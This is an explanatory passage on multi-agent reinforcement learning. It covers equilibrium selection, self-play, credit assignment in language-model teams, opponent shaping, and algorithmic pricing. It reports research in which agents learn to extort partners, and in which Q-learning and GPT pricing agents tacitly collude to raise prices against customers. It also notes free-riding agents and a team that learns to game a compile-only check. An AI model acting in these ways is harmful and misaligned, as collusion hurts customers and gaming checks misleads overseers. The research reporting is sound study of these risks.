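Agents may also fail because a game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both of those outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each driver picks a side at random with equal probability, and they collide half the time.

Gradient learning will usually take the drivers to one of the two good equilibria, but their starting points determine which. If one driver keeps right with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.3, the second driver's preference for the left is stronger than the first's for the right, so with equal learning rates both end up on the left. Another pair might just as easily end up on the right. Each driver avoids collisions with its own partner but will collide with a driver from the other pair every time.

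A central planner would have no difficulty, because it would choose both drivers' actions at once and either side is optimal. Garrido-Merchán writes that treating a game with a shared payoff as a single decision problem preserves the best achievable value. However, it loses the information about which of several best joint actions each agent will pick. *α-Rank* (2019), which evaluates agents by simulating how populations of them evolve, shows a similar tie in a game where two players prefer different meeting places. The simulated populations spend equal time in each of the two good equilibria.

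When the equilibria differ in value, learners can settle on the worse one. Suppose the coding and testing agents earn 4 each if both switch to a new test framework. An agent that keeps the old one earns 3 whatever the other does, and an agent that switches alone earns 0. Switching is the better choice only if the other agent switches with a probability above 3/4. Early in training, when both choose roughly at random, switching earns 2 on average and staying earns 3. Both therefore learn to stay, although both would earn more if they switched together. Agents that learn independently with some noise tend to favour the safer equilibrium over the more rewarding one, which Garrido-Merchán lists among their known failures.

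### What a learning agent should aim at

Given these results, it isn't obvious that Nash equilibrium is the right goal. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) argue in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that researchers in the field were pursuing several distinct aims and should keep them apart.

The same learning rule can be good or bad depending on the aim. Someone who uses learning to compute an equilibrium needs the rule to converge. A psychologist who uses it to describe how people adapt needs the rule to make the mistakes people make. The software company wants its coding agent to do well with the reviewers and engineers it meets, so an equilibrium matters only if they play their part of it. A rock-paper-scissors player that chooses each option a third of the time is playing its equilibrium strategy, but it only breaks even on average against an opponent that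 always plays rock, when it could win every round by playing paper.

Stone (2007) replied in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that multi-agent learning, as AI researchers understand it, covers more than game theory can usefully frame. The coding agent's situation partly supports him, because nobody can write down the payoffs of every engineer and agent it works with, and those payoffs change when people leave or vendors retrain their models.

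Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose predicting what learners do from the learning process itself. Their prediction is the set of states that the process can return to if it receives arbitrarily small nudges. This set includes cycles, which equilibrium leaves out, but it can also include too much. In the game about the product $xy$, players with infinitely small steps return to every point they visit, so the predicted set is the entire plane.

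### Why self-play works in two-player zero-sum games

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Self-play has been most successful in two-player games with opposed interests, such as Go and backgammon. In these games, an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to earn at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent. Different equilibrium policies are also interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one an unfamiliar opponent has learned.

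Self-play can find such a policy even if the players never settle down. Let $u$ be the first player's payoff, so that the second player's is $-u$. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the players' average policies over a long run of a matrix game, and $\bar{u}$ the average payoff. Suppose neither player could have earned more than $\varepsilon$ extra per round by using one fixed policy throughout. Then

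$$\max_x u(x, \bar{y}) - \varepsilon \;\le\; \bar{u} \;\le\; \min_y u(\bar{x}, y) + \varepsilon$$

The left side holds because the first player has no better fixed policy, and the right side because the second player has none. Together they mean that the best reply to $\bar{y}$ earns at most $2\varepsilon$ more than $\bar{x}$ earns against its worst opponent. The average policies are therefore close to an equilibrium, though the policies in any single round may be far from one. Milionis and colleagues cite cases in which the averages converge while the players cycle or behave chaotically.

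The right side of the inequality applies only when the second player's gain is the first player's loss. Otherwise, the same kind of learning leads only to coarse correlated equilibria. The guarantee against strangers no longer holds either, as the example of the drivers shows.

The guarantee no longer holds with three players, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. Choosing at random is an equilibrium policy and earns 0 on average if everyone uses it. But if the other two always choose heads, a player who chooses at random differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average.

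### Forgetting how to beat old rivals

Training only against the latest version of a rival can cause forgetting even in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose an agent starts with rock. A successor trained against it learns paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Each version beats the one before it, so the training record shows only wins, but the third version, scissors, loses every game to the first. The agent has lost the ability to beat rock because its training data no longer included an opponent that plays rock.

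Fictitious play, a method from the early 1950s, instead trains the agent against the average of all past play. If the agent again starts with rock, and switches to the new answer whenever two are tied, it then plays paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, and so on. After 102 rounds it has played rock 34 times, paper 35 times and scissors 33 times, so its average is close to the equilibrium of one third each.

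The cycle of latest answers also averages one third for each move, but this matches the equilibrium only because the game is symmetrical. If a win with rock pays 2 and the other wins pay 1, the equilibrium is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half and scissors a quarter. Answering the latest opponent still produces equal thirds, and an opponent that always plays rock could win an average of a third of a point per round against that mixture. Fictitious play approaches the correct proportions, since it provably converges in two-player zero-sum games. That guarantee does not extend to other games, and Hart and Mas-Colell cite a 1964 example by Lloyd Shapley in which fictitious play fails to converge.

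Fictitious play is in effect replay with old opponents instead of old examples. DeepMind applied the idea on a large scale to train AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a training league that kept frozen copies of past agents as opponents. The main agents played 35% of their matches against themselves and 50% against past members of the league. The remaining 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and agents trained to exploit them.

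The league also matched agents more often with difficult opponents. If an agent beats an old rival with probability $p$, it meets that rival with a probability proportional to $(1-p)^k$, where $k$ sets how strong the preference is. With $k = 2$, a rival it beats half the time has a weight of 0.25 and one it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the agent plays the harder rival 25 times as often. If it starts losing to the easier one, that rival's weight rises, and the agent practises the skill it has begun to lose.

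AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. In a comparison of training methods, plain self-play also produced highly rated agents, but they forgot more and won less often against their most difficult past version. A rating can therefore hide the loss of particular skills, as an average score can when a single agent learns several tasks.

The league has the usual drawbacks of replay. It must store every old opponent and use most of its matches to play them. Its agents can practice only against strategies that some member has found, so the league includes exploiting agents to look for new ones.

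### Partners who change

Cooperating agents can forget each other's habits in the same way. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Good teams develop conventions, for example that a hint about a card's colour means "play this card now". Each convention is an equilibrium, like driving on the left or on the right, and separate training runs can settle on different ones. Agents trained in self-play therefore often fail with partners from another run.

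*Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (Nekoei et al., 2021) turned this into a test of continual learning called Lifelong Hanabi. The researchers first used different methods to train a pool of agents. A learner then played with several of them, adapting to each partner before meeting the next. Afterwards, the researchers tested it with its earlier partners, to measure forgetting, and with agents it had never met. They report that learners trained this way coordinated well with unfamiliar partners. Meeting a series of partners evidently discourages a learner from relying on one private convention.

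The partners in this test do not learn while they play. The learner's partner changes abruptly, but not because of the learner's behaviour, so the test leaves out the feedback that makes the patch game cycle. It is a good model of the company replacing its reviewing agent, but it poorly represents two agents that keep adapting to each other.

A learner could also treat its partner's convention as a hidden variable and infer it instead of relearning. Khetarpal and colleagues say this approach underlies much of the theory of multi-agent reinforcement learning. It works only if the learner still has the skills that each convention requires and the new partner resembles one it has met before.

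## How a team of agents learns who deserves the credit

Credit assignment means working out which action, or which agent, caused a reward. It is hard in a team even when all the members share a goal. Suppose agents A and B are given a shared task, and A solves it while B does nothing. If training gives both agents the team's reward, it makes B's idleness more likely next time, along with A's work.

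Averaging over many runs corrects this mistake, as it does for a single agent's useless actions, but the noise grows with the team. Suppose each member completes its own subtask half the time, and each completed subtask adds 1 to the shared reward. An agent's own success always adds 1, while its teammates' total has a standard deviation of 0.5 with one teammate and 5 with 100. In the larger team, an agent therefore needs about 100 times as many runs to detect the effect of its own work. Until then, an agent that contributes little can keep collecting the full reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists this free-riding among the recurring failures of language-model teams.

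### Comparing the result with one agent missing

Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described in 2001, pay each agent for what the team would have lost without it:

$$D^i = R(\mathbf{a}) - R(\mathbf{a}^{-i}, c^i)$$

Here $R$ is the team's reward, $\mathbf{a}$ is what all the agents did, and $c^i$ is a default action for agent $i$, such as doing nothing. Without A, the team would have earned 0, so A gets 10. Without B, it would still have earned 10, so B gets 0. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so an agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's reward.

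If both agents solve the task, however, each gets a difference reward of 0, because the team would still have earned 10 without it, so neither has an incentive to keep working. If only B stops, A's difference reward returns to 10 and A keeps working, but if both stop at about the same time, the task goes undone until one of them happens to try again.

The Shapley value, an older idea from game theory, avoids the double zero by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. If both agents solve the task, whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5 on average. But this rewards B for repeating work A has already done. The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation, since a team of ten has 1,024 subsets, including the empty set and the full team.

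### Central critics and divided values

Researchers usually couldn't rerun the environment without one agent, so they trained a network, called a central critic, to predict what would have happened. During training, the critic receives the full state and every agent's action. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without the critic. This method suits a developer that trains the whole team.

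COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses the critic to compare an agent's action with what that agent usually does:

$$A^i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid o^i)\, Q(s, \mathbf{a}^{-i}, b)$$

$Q$ is the critic's estimate of the team's future reward, $o^i$ is what agent $i$ observes, and $b$ runs over the actions it could have taken. The sum, called a counterfactual baseline, averages $Q$ over those actions while holding the other agents' actions fixed.

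Suppose A and B each solve the task half the time. If A works while B is idle, the team earns 10. With B idle, A would earn the team 10 half the time, so A's baseline is 5 and its advantage is +5. B's advantage is 0. If both are idle, each has an advantage of −5, which pushes both towards working. If both work, each has an advantage of 0, as with difference rewards. The push to work weakens as a teammate becomes reliable, because an agent's work then rarely changes the result.

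Value decomposition divides the critic's estimate between the agents. The simplest version, VDN (2017), adds up one value per agent:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_i Q^i(o^i, a^i)$$

Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest value, and these choices together maximise the total. But a sum can't represent duplicated work. In the example, the true values are 0 if nobody works and 10 otherwise. The closest sum, by least squares, gives 2.5 for no workers, 7.5 for one and 12.5 for two, so it overvalues the second worker. QMIX, a later method, lets the total be any function of the agents' values that never falls when one of them rises, and it can represent this case exactly. It still fails if two agents can edit the same file and the build passes only when exactly one does. Whether an edit helps then depends on what the other agent does, so an agent can't rank its own actions separately.

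### What changes when agents write text

These methods assume short lists of actions and a fixed team. A language-model agent's action is a whole message, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token messages, too many for COMA to sum over. Some systems also create agents during a run. According to Zhang, assigning Shapley credit in a team whose membership depends on its own decisions is still an open problem.

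Assigning credit over time also becomes harder. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a second survey by the same author, cites an experiment on software repair in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If the final patch fails because of one wrong command at turn 3, GRPO penalises the dozens of sensible commands after it just as much. A few decisions often determine the outcome, but developers can rarely identify them in advance. In a team, one of these decisions may be to send a message that changes what several other agents do for hundreds of steps, such as a reviewer's warning that a plan cannot work.

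GRPO can also misassign credit when agents' rewards differ. Suppose two attempts by the coding agent earn 0.1 and 0.3, and two by a search agent earn 0.8 and 1.0. The average of all four is 0.55, so GRPO treats both coding attempts as bad and both search attempts as good. Dr. MAS, a 2026 method, compares each agent's attempts only with that agent's own average. Zhang reports that with this change, training stayed stable where standard GRPO for teams diverged, and scores on mathematics tasks rose by 5.6 points.

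Even with unlimited logs of past work, we can't always tell who deserves credit. Suppose the coding agent clears the build cache in half its jobs, exactly when the cache has a fault that the logs don't record, and every job succeeds. If clearing never does harm but skipping it would have ruined the jobs with a faulty cache, then clearing raises the average success rate by 0.5 compared with skipping. If skipping never does harm but clearing would have ruined the jobs with a healthy cache, then clearing lowers the rate by 0.5. The logs would be the same in both cases, which illustrates Zhang's proof that text records alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

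### Running the alternative

The ambiguity disappears if a developer can return to the decision and try the other action. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, observe that developers can do this when a team communicates only through recorded text. If the record of a run, called the trace, contains everything that later agents can read, the developer can replace any message and rerun the team from that point.

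Their method, C3, has an agent write several alternative messages at the same point. The team then finishes the task several times from each one. If every alternative has the same number of continuations, the credit for alternative $j$ out of $n$ is

$$\hat{A}_j = \bar{R}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \bar{R}_k$$

where $\bar{R}_j$ is its average final reward.

Suppose a planning agent writes two plans for a bug fix, and a coding agent writes four patches from each. Three patches from the first plan pass the tests, but only one from the second does. Each plan's score is its pass rate minus the other's, so the first plan gets $0.75 - 0.25 = +0.5$ and the second gets −0.5. The method then compares each patch from the first plan with the average of the other three, which gives the failed patch −1 and each of the others +1/3. The coding agent is therefore penalized for the failed patch, while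 the planner is still rewarded for the plan. The two plans and eight patches make ten messages, whereas eight independent runs would need sixteen because each would have its own plan.

Deleting an agent's message, as a difference reward would, can distort the estimate of its credit, because the next agent finds a blank where it expected a plan and may behave as it never would in a normal run. Chen and colleagues prove that more runs don't remove this distortion. It shifts the credit for every alternative at a given point by the same amount, so it matters mainly when a developer compares credit between agents.

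To test C3's accuracy, researchers compared its ranking of alternative messages in a two-agent team with a reference ranking based on 16 new continuations of each message. C3's ranking, based on four continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest score that could be expected. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, and training it on up to four times as much data didn't close the gap.

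The noise in C3's estimates depends on the number of continuations and how much the outcomes vary, not directly on the size of the team. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the variance of an estimate is a third of that of a single outcome. But credit can still become useless in larger teams. The researchers split each set of continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the opening messages the same way. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Noise roughly doubled between the shortest and longest chains, while the real differences between alternatives shrank by a factor of about 25. The first agent's wording hardly affected the result of the ten-agent chain, so even an exact estimate of its effect would give the agent little to learn from.

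Two-agent teams trained with C3, using a model with 4 billion weights, scored 82.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Teams trained with one score for the whole run reached 74.5%, and teams trained with a central critic reached 69.3%. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, so part of the gain may reflect shorter answers. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a partly different set of tests, C3 improved on the untrained team by an average of 2.3 points and the central critic by 1.2. That comparison used only one trained model per method.

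C3's guarantee depends on restoring everything that affects the outcome. A company can restore its code and test environment from a snapshot, but it can't make an engineer forget one version of a question after reading it, or take back an email that an agent has sent.

### Credit written in words

*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) also uses a central critic, but its critic is a language model that gives feedback as text. The critic reads the complete record of a run and explains how each agent's actions helped or harmed the result. Another model call turns each explanation into suggested changes to that agent's instructions. After several runs, the system combines the suggestions, drops those that seem to be due to chance, and rewrites the instructions without changing the models' weights.

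They tested it with GPT-3.5-turbo on language tasks and GPT-4o-mini on games, both old models by 2026. The results below are after five rounds of revision. The first three rows are percentages and the last two are game scores:

| Test | Best fixed instructions | Best other method that revises them | LangMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts | 38.8 | 59.1 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics | 23.8 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
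| Programming | 59.5 | 70.1 | 73.2 |
| Two cooks who must pass items to each other | 73.3 | 138.5 | 148.9 |
| Twenty pistons that push a ball together | −3.8 | 14.3 | 22.9 |

On the language tasks, most of the improvement came from simply revising the agents' instructions. The best competing methods, which do this without separating the agents' contributions, scored within one to three points of Yao and colleagues' system. Separate credit mattered more in the game with 20 agents, as expected if a shared verdict becomes less informative in a larger team. When Yao and colleagues removed separate credit from their system, its scores fell in both games.

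In the programming task, two agents that began with identical roles became an implementer and a reviewer without being told to. This result is encouraging for the software company, and an engineer could read the revised instructions. But the critic only predicts who was responsible, and LangMARL doesn't rerun the task to check. The critic may therefore attribute a fault in the plan to the coding agent. The method also assumes a fixed team, and the researchers name long software projects as a weakness, because errors spread over hundreds of steps.

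### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI took a simpler approach with Kimi K2.5, a model released in early 2026. In its Agent Swarm, an orchestrator agent splits a task and hands the parts to sub-agents. Kimi's announcement describes up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, with no roles fixed in advance. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), training updates only the orchestrator, and the training objective leaves out the sub-agents' actions.

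Training only the orchestrator avoids having to divide credit between it and the sub-agents. That division is hard because a search sub-agent may do its job perfectly in a run that fails, or make a mistake that the orchestrator corrects. The orchestrator treats the sub-agents' reports as observations, and because the sub-agents don't change, it doesn't have to keep adapting to other agents that are also learning.

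The orchestrator still needs a reason to try delegating. It may begin by doing everything itself and so never discover that delegation helps. Zhang gives its reward as

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term rewards the final result, and the second rewards work done in parallel. The third rewards sub-agents for finishing their parts, since an orchestrator could otherwise earn the parallel bonus by starting sub-agents that do nothing useful. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that eventually only the final result is rewarded, but it hasn't published the schedule. If the bonuses vanish too early, the orchestrator may go back to working alone.

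Moonshot also counts the steps in the longest branch of work instead of the total steps. If three sub-agents take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 40. An even split of the same work would count as 20. This favours divisions that save time. Moonshot claims that the swarm answers up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Even with unlimited sub-agents and no overhead, a 4.5-fold speedup is possible only if at least 78% of the single agent's time goes on work that can run in parallel, so the figure can't apply to mostly sequential tasks.

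Freezing the sub-agents prevents them from improving their skills. If a sub-agent keeps leaving file names out of its reports, the orchestrator can learn to ask for them, but the sub-agent can't learn to include them. The orchestrator also adapts to these particular sub-agents, so it would presumably have to adapt again if any were replaced.

Freezing the sub-agents also doesn't solve credit assignment within the orchestrator's own run. If the orchestrator creates a sub-agent and the task succeeds, there is no way to tell from that run whether the task would have succeeded without one. Zhang found no work among the 84 in his survey that trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. The alternative is to train all the agents together, which lets the sub-agents improve but brings back the problem of dividing credit and the instability that Dr. MAS is meant to fix.

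### What teams gain and lose

Much of the evidence about agent teams comes from models that developers prompted, rather than trained, to cooperate. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and competitors separately, teams with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On a planning task where each step depends on the one before, every team structure scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

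When the token budget is fixed, every message between agents takes up tokens that a single agent could have used on the problem. Working in parallel can make up for this, but in sequential work a team gains little from its extra members and can lose information at each handover. Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped little or did harm once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks.

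They report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator, which can catch some mistakes before they spread. These figures can't be ratios of failed tasks, because 17 times any failure rate above 6% is more than 100%. They are more useful as evidence that checking helps than for predicting how often a team will fail.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in records of several popular systems. They sorted these into three groups, which were poor design of roles and instructions, misunderstandings between agents, and weak checking of results. For example, agents withheld information that a teammate needed, ignored each other's messages or stopped too early.

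Better credit assignment could plausibly reduce some of these failures. Under C3, for example, a message that leaves out a necessary fact would receive less credit than one that includes it. But training can't fix weak checking if the same check supplies the reward. A team rewarded whenever its program compiles will learn to write programs that compile, whether or not they work.

The evidence on trained teams is narrower. C3's gains come from two agents solving mathematics problems. SHARP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling smaller teams, improved results by an average of 23.7% over single agents and 14.1% over other multi-agent methods, according to Zhang's survey of credit assignment. The survey of orchestration found that most benchmarks measure only whether the task succeeded, so they don't show whether a gain came from better cooperation or from more computation. None of these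 studies repeats Kim and colleagues' comparison using trained teams, so it is unclear whether training would remove the losses on sequential tasks.

Teams of agents can carry out large projects. Zhang describes one in which 16 parallel copies of Claude wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines over roughly 2,000 sessions. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it trained Claude to coordinate, and the project had no single-agent comparison, so it doesn't show what the team added. The software company has a stronger reason to use a team when it has 20 unrelated bugs to fix. A single bug whose diagnosis determines every later step probably suits one agent better.

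## What agents learn when their interests partly conflict

Between teams with a shared goal and zero-sum games lie mixed-motive settings, where agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose the company's coding agent shares a code library with another firm's agent. Each week, each agent can repair the faults it finds in the library, or work around them and leave the repairs to the other. Each cell gives the coding agent's reward, then the other agent's:

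| | Other agent repairs | Other agent works around |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent repairs | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Coding agent works around | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with repairing as cooperation and working around the faults as defection. It is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which choices that are best for each agent alone leave all of them worse off.

### Why independent learners end up defecting

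If the other agent cooperates with probability $q$, the coding agent earns $3q$ on average by cooperating and $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$ by defecting. Defecting earns $1 + q$ more, whatever $q$ is. An agent that treats its partner as part of the environment therefore learns to defect. If both agents do this, each earns 1 a week instead of the 3 it would earn if both cooperated.

Repetition makes cooperation worthwhile if the partner punishes defection. Suppose the partner cooperates until the coding agent first defects, and then defects forever. With discount factor $\gamma$, permanent cooperation is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later week, so cooperation pays if

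$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4\gamma$, or $\gamma \ge 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14.

A milder partner might play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move. The coding agent could then alternate between defecting and cooperating, for rewards of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation earns more than this only if $\gamma$ is above 2/3, so the milder punishment works only on a more patient agent.

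Independent learners seldom discover any of this. Early in training, the partner's choices are nearly random and don't depend on the agent's earlier actions. Defection brings an immediate gain and no later penalty, so both agents learn to defect before either learns to punish. After that, an agent that cooperates while its partner defects earns 0. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used a version with rewards of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98.

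### Taking the other agent's learning into account

In opponent shaping, an agent takes account of how its own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, has agent 1 maximise the reward it will get after agent 2's next learning step. The update is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

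Here $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the agents' weights, $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected total rewards, and $\delta$ and $\eta$ their learning rates. The term $\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1$ is the ordinary gradient step. The factor $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how agent 1's expected reward changes with agent 2's weights, and the factor $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ measures how agent 1's weights affect the gradient agent 2 follows. Their product moves agent 1 towards behaviour that teaches agent 2 to do what benefits agent 1.

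Suppose agent 1 repays cooperation with cooperation in the next round with probability $k$, and otherwise defects. Agent 2 cooperates with probability $q$. With the rewards in the table, their averages over a long game are

$$V^1 = 1 + 4q - kq - kq^2, \qquad V^2 = 1 - q + 4kq - kq^2$$

At $k = q = 0.5$, the ordinary gradient for $k$ is −0.75, because reciprocating cooperation lowers agent 1's immediate payoff. An independent learner would therefore reciprocate less. But agent 1 gains 3 per unit increase in $q$, and each unit increase in $k$ raises agent 2's gradient towards cooperation by 3. LOLA adds the product of these two effects, scaled by agent 2's learning rate $\eta$, so its full gradient is $-0.75 + 9\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 1/12, agent 1 learns to reciprocate more often.

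LOLA also stabilises learning in some games of pure conflict. In the earlier game over the product $xy$, with both learning rates at 0.1, its updates are the same as the extragradient steps that brought the players towards equilibrium.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. The researchers also tested a grid game in which an agent earns a point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its colour. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

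These results assume that each agent knows the other's weights, rewards and learning rule. An agent can instead estimate the other's policy from its moves, but in the coin game this reduced the share of own-colour coins to about 60%. The company wouldn't know how another firm trains its agent, so its estimates could be even worse. LOLA also accounts for only one learning step ahead and assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, because each is trying to shape the other's learning.

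### How shaping can exploit a partner

A LOLA agent paired with an independent learner earned −1.28 on average, and its partner earned −1.54. The partner did better than it would have with another independent learner, but it gained less than the LOLA agent.

The example with $k$ shows how such an unequal split can last. If agent 1 repays cooperation only 60% of the time, agent 2 cannot do better in a long game than by always cooperating. Agent 2 then earns 1.8 per round and agent 1 earns 3.8. Researchers call this extortion because agent 2 accepts a poor deal to avoid a worse one.

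Language models can learn to shape each other's learning without LOLA's derivatives. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents on repeated games, using a language model with 2 billion weights for each agent. Without shaping, the pairs settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, with a reward of 1 each. The researchers then made one agent a shaper, which saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its weights only after five games. Its partner updated after every game of 20 rounds, so the shaper could learn from how its partner changed between games.

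Shapers steered their partners into exploitable behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games, and improved the joint result in cooperative games. The agents answered with a single letter per round, so the experiment shows that language models can learn shaping but not that they would do it in ordinary work.

### Cooperation from varied partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without designating one as the shaper. They trained small networks that took the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma as input. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies chosen at random, without being told which kind of partner it had. The agents learned to cooperate with each other, even when trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning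 method. They defected if the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told them at the start which kind of partner they had.

The researchers explain this by training the stages separately. An agent trained against varied fixed partners learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. This ability made it exploitable, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both mostly cooperated.

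Weis and colleagues suggest that the same could happen with large language models, which already adapt to what is in their context and train on varied data, but they did not test one. The ordinary pairs in Garcia Segura and colleagues' study did defect, but each model had only the previous round to adapt to.

### Pricing programs that learned to collude

Cooperation between sellers can harm their customers. In one common model, two firms make a product at a cost of 1 per unit, and firm $i$ sells

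$$q_i = 100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units at price $p_i$. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 each. If both charge 1.92, as a monopolist owning both would, each earns about 34. If one charges 1.47 and the other 1.92, they earn about 37 and 12. This is another prisoner's dilemma, with the high price as cooperation.

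Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set prices in this market. Each program chose among 15 prices and saw only the prices from the previous period. It began by choosing at random and gradually stopped experimenting. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. The researchers measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

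$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a firm's average profit, $\pi^N$ its profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ its profit at the monopoly price. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the gain was between 70% and 90%. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices could also come from programs that had learned badly and missed profitable chances to undercut each other. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, so the programs usually earned more by keeping prices high.

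The programs never punished each other permanently. Because they experimented, they would eventually have triggered such punishment by accident and stayed trapped in it, so they learned to restore cooperation instead. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 16%, little more than the 12% that the coarse set of prices could produce by itself. This fits the theory, since future punishment deters only an agent that values future profit.

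The main objection is that the programs learned too slowly to matter. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 2,300 years at one price a day or 19 months at one a minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue, though prices began to rise well before the programs settled. Critics also argue that competitors could exploit such programs. The researchers found little left to exploit after training, but they did not test this during training.

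### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training period because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of each firm in a market for 300 periods. The agents saw recent prices and their own sales, and kept notes between periods. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of colluding, and could communicate only through prices.

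One version of the instructions repeated the importance of profit. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit version led to higher ones, sometimes above the monopoly price. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profit version. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods:

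| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, told to focus on profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

By Calvano and colleagues' measure, the profit gains are about 55% for GPT-4 and 43% for GPT-5.2. If both GPT-5.2 firms had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32. They earned less, which suggests that their prices often differed or rose too high, so part of the overpricing was probably a mistake.

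The evidence that GPT-4 agents punish price cuts is weaker than the evidence for the Q-learning programs. With the profit instructions, a GPT-4 agent lowered its price by about 0.01 after its rival cut by 0.10, and the effect persisted for several periods. If that were the full response, a firm that permanently lowered its price from 1.78 to 1.55 would see its rival's price fall by less than 0.05, and by the demand formula its own profit would rise from 32.3 to 33.4. The 0.01 figure is an average over ordinary price changes and may understate the response to a large cut, but the researchers did not test this by forcing one.

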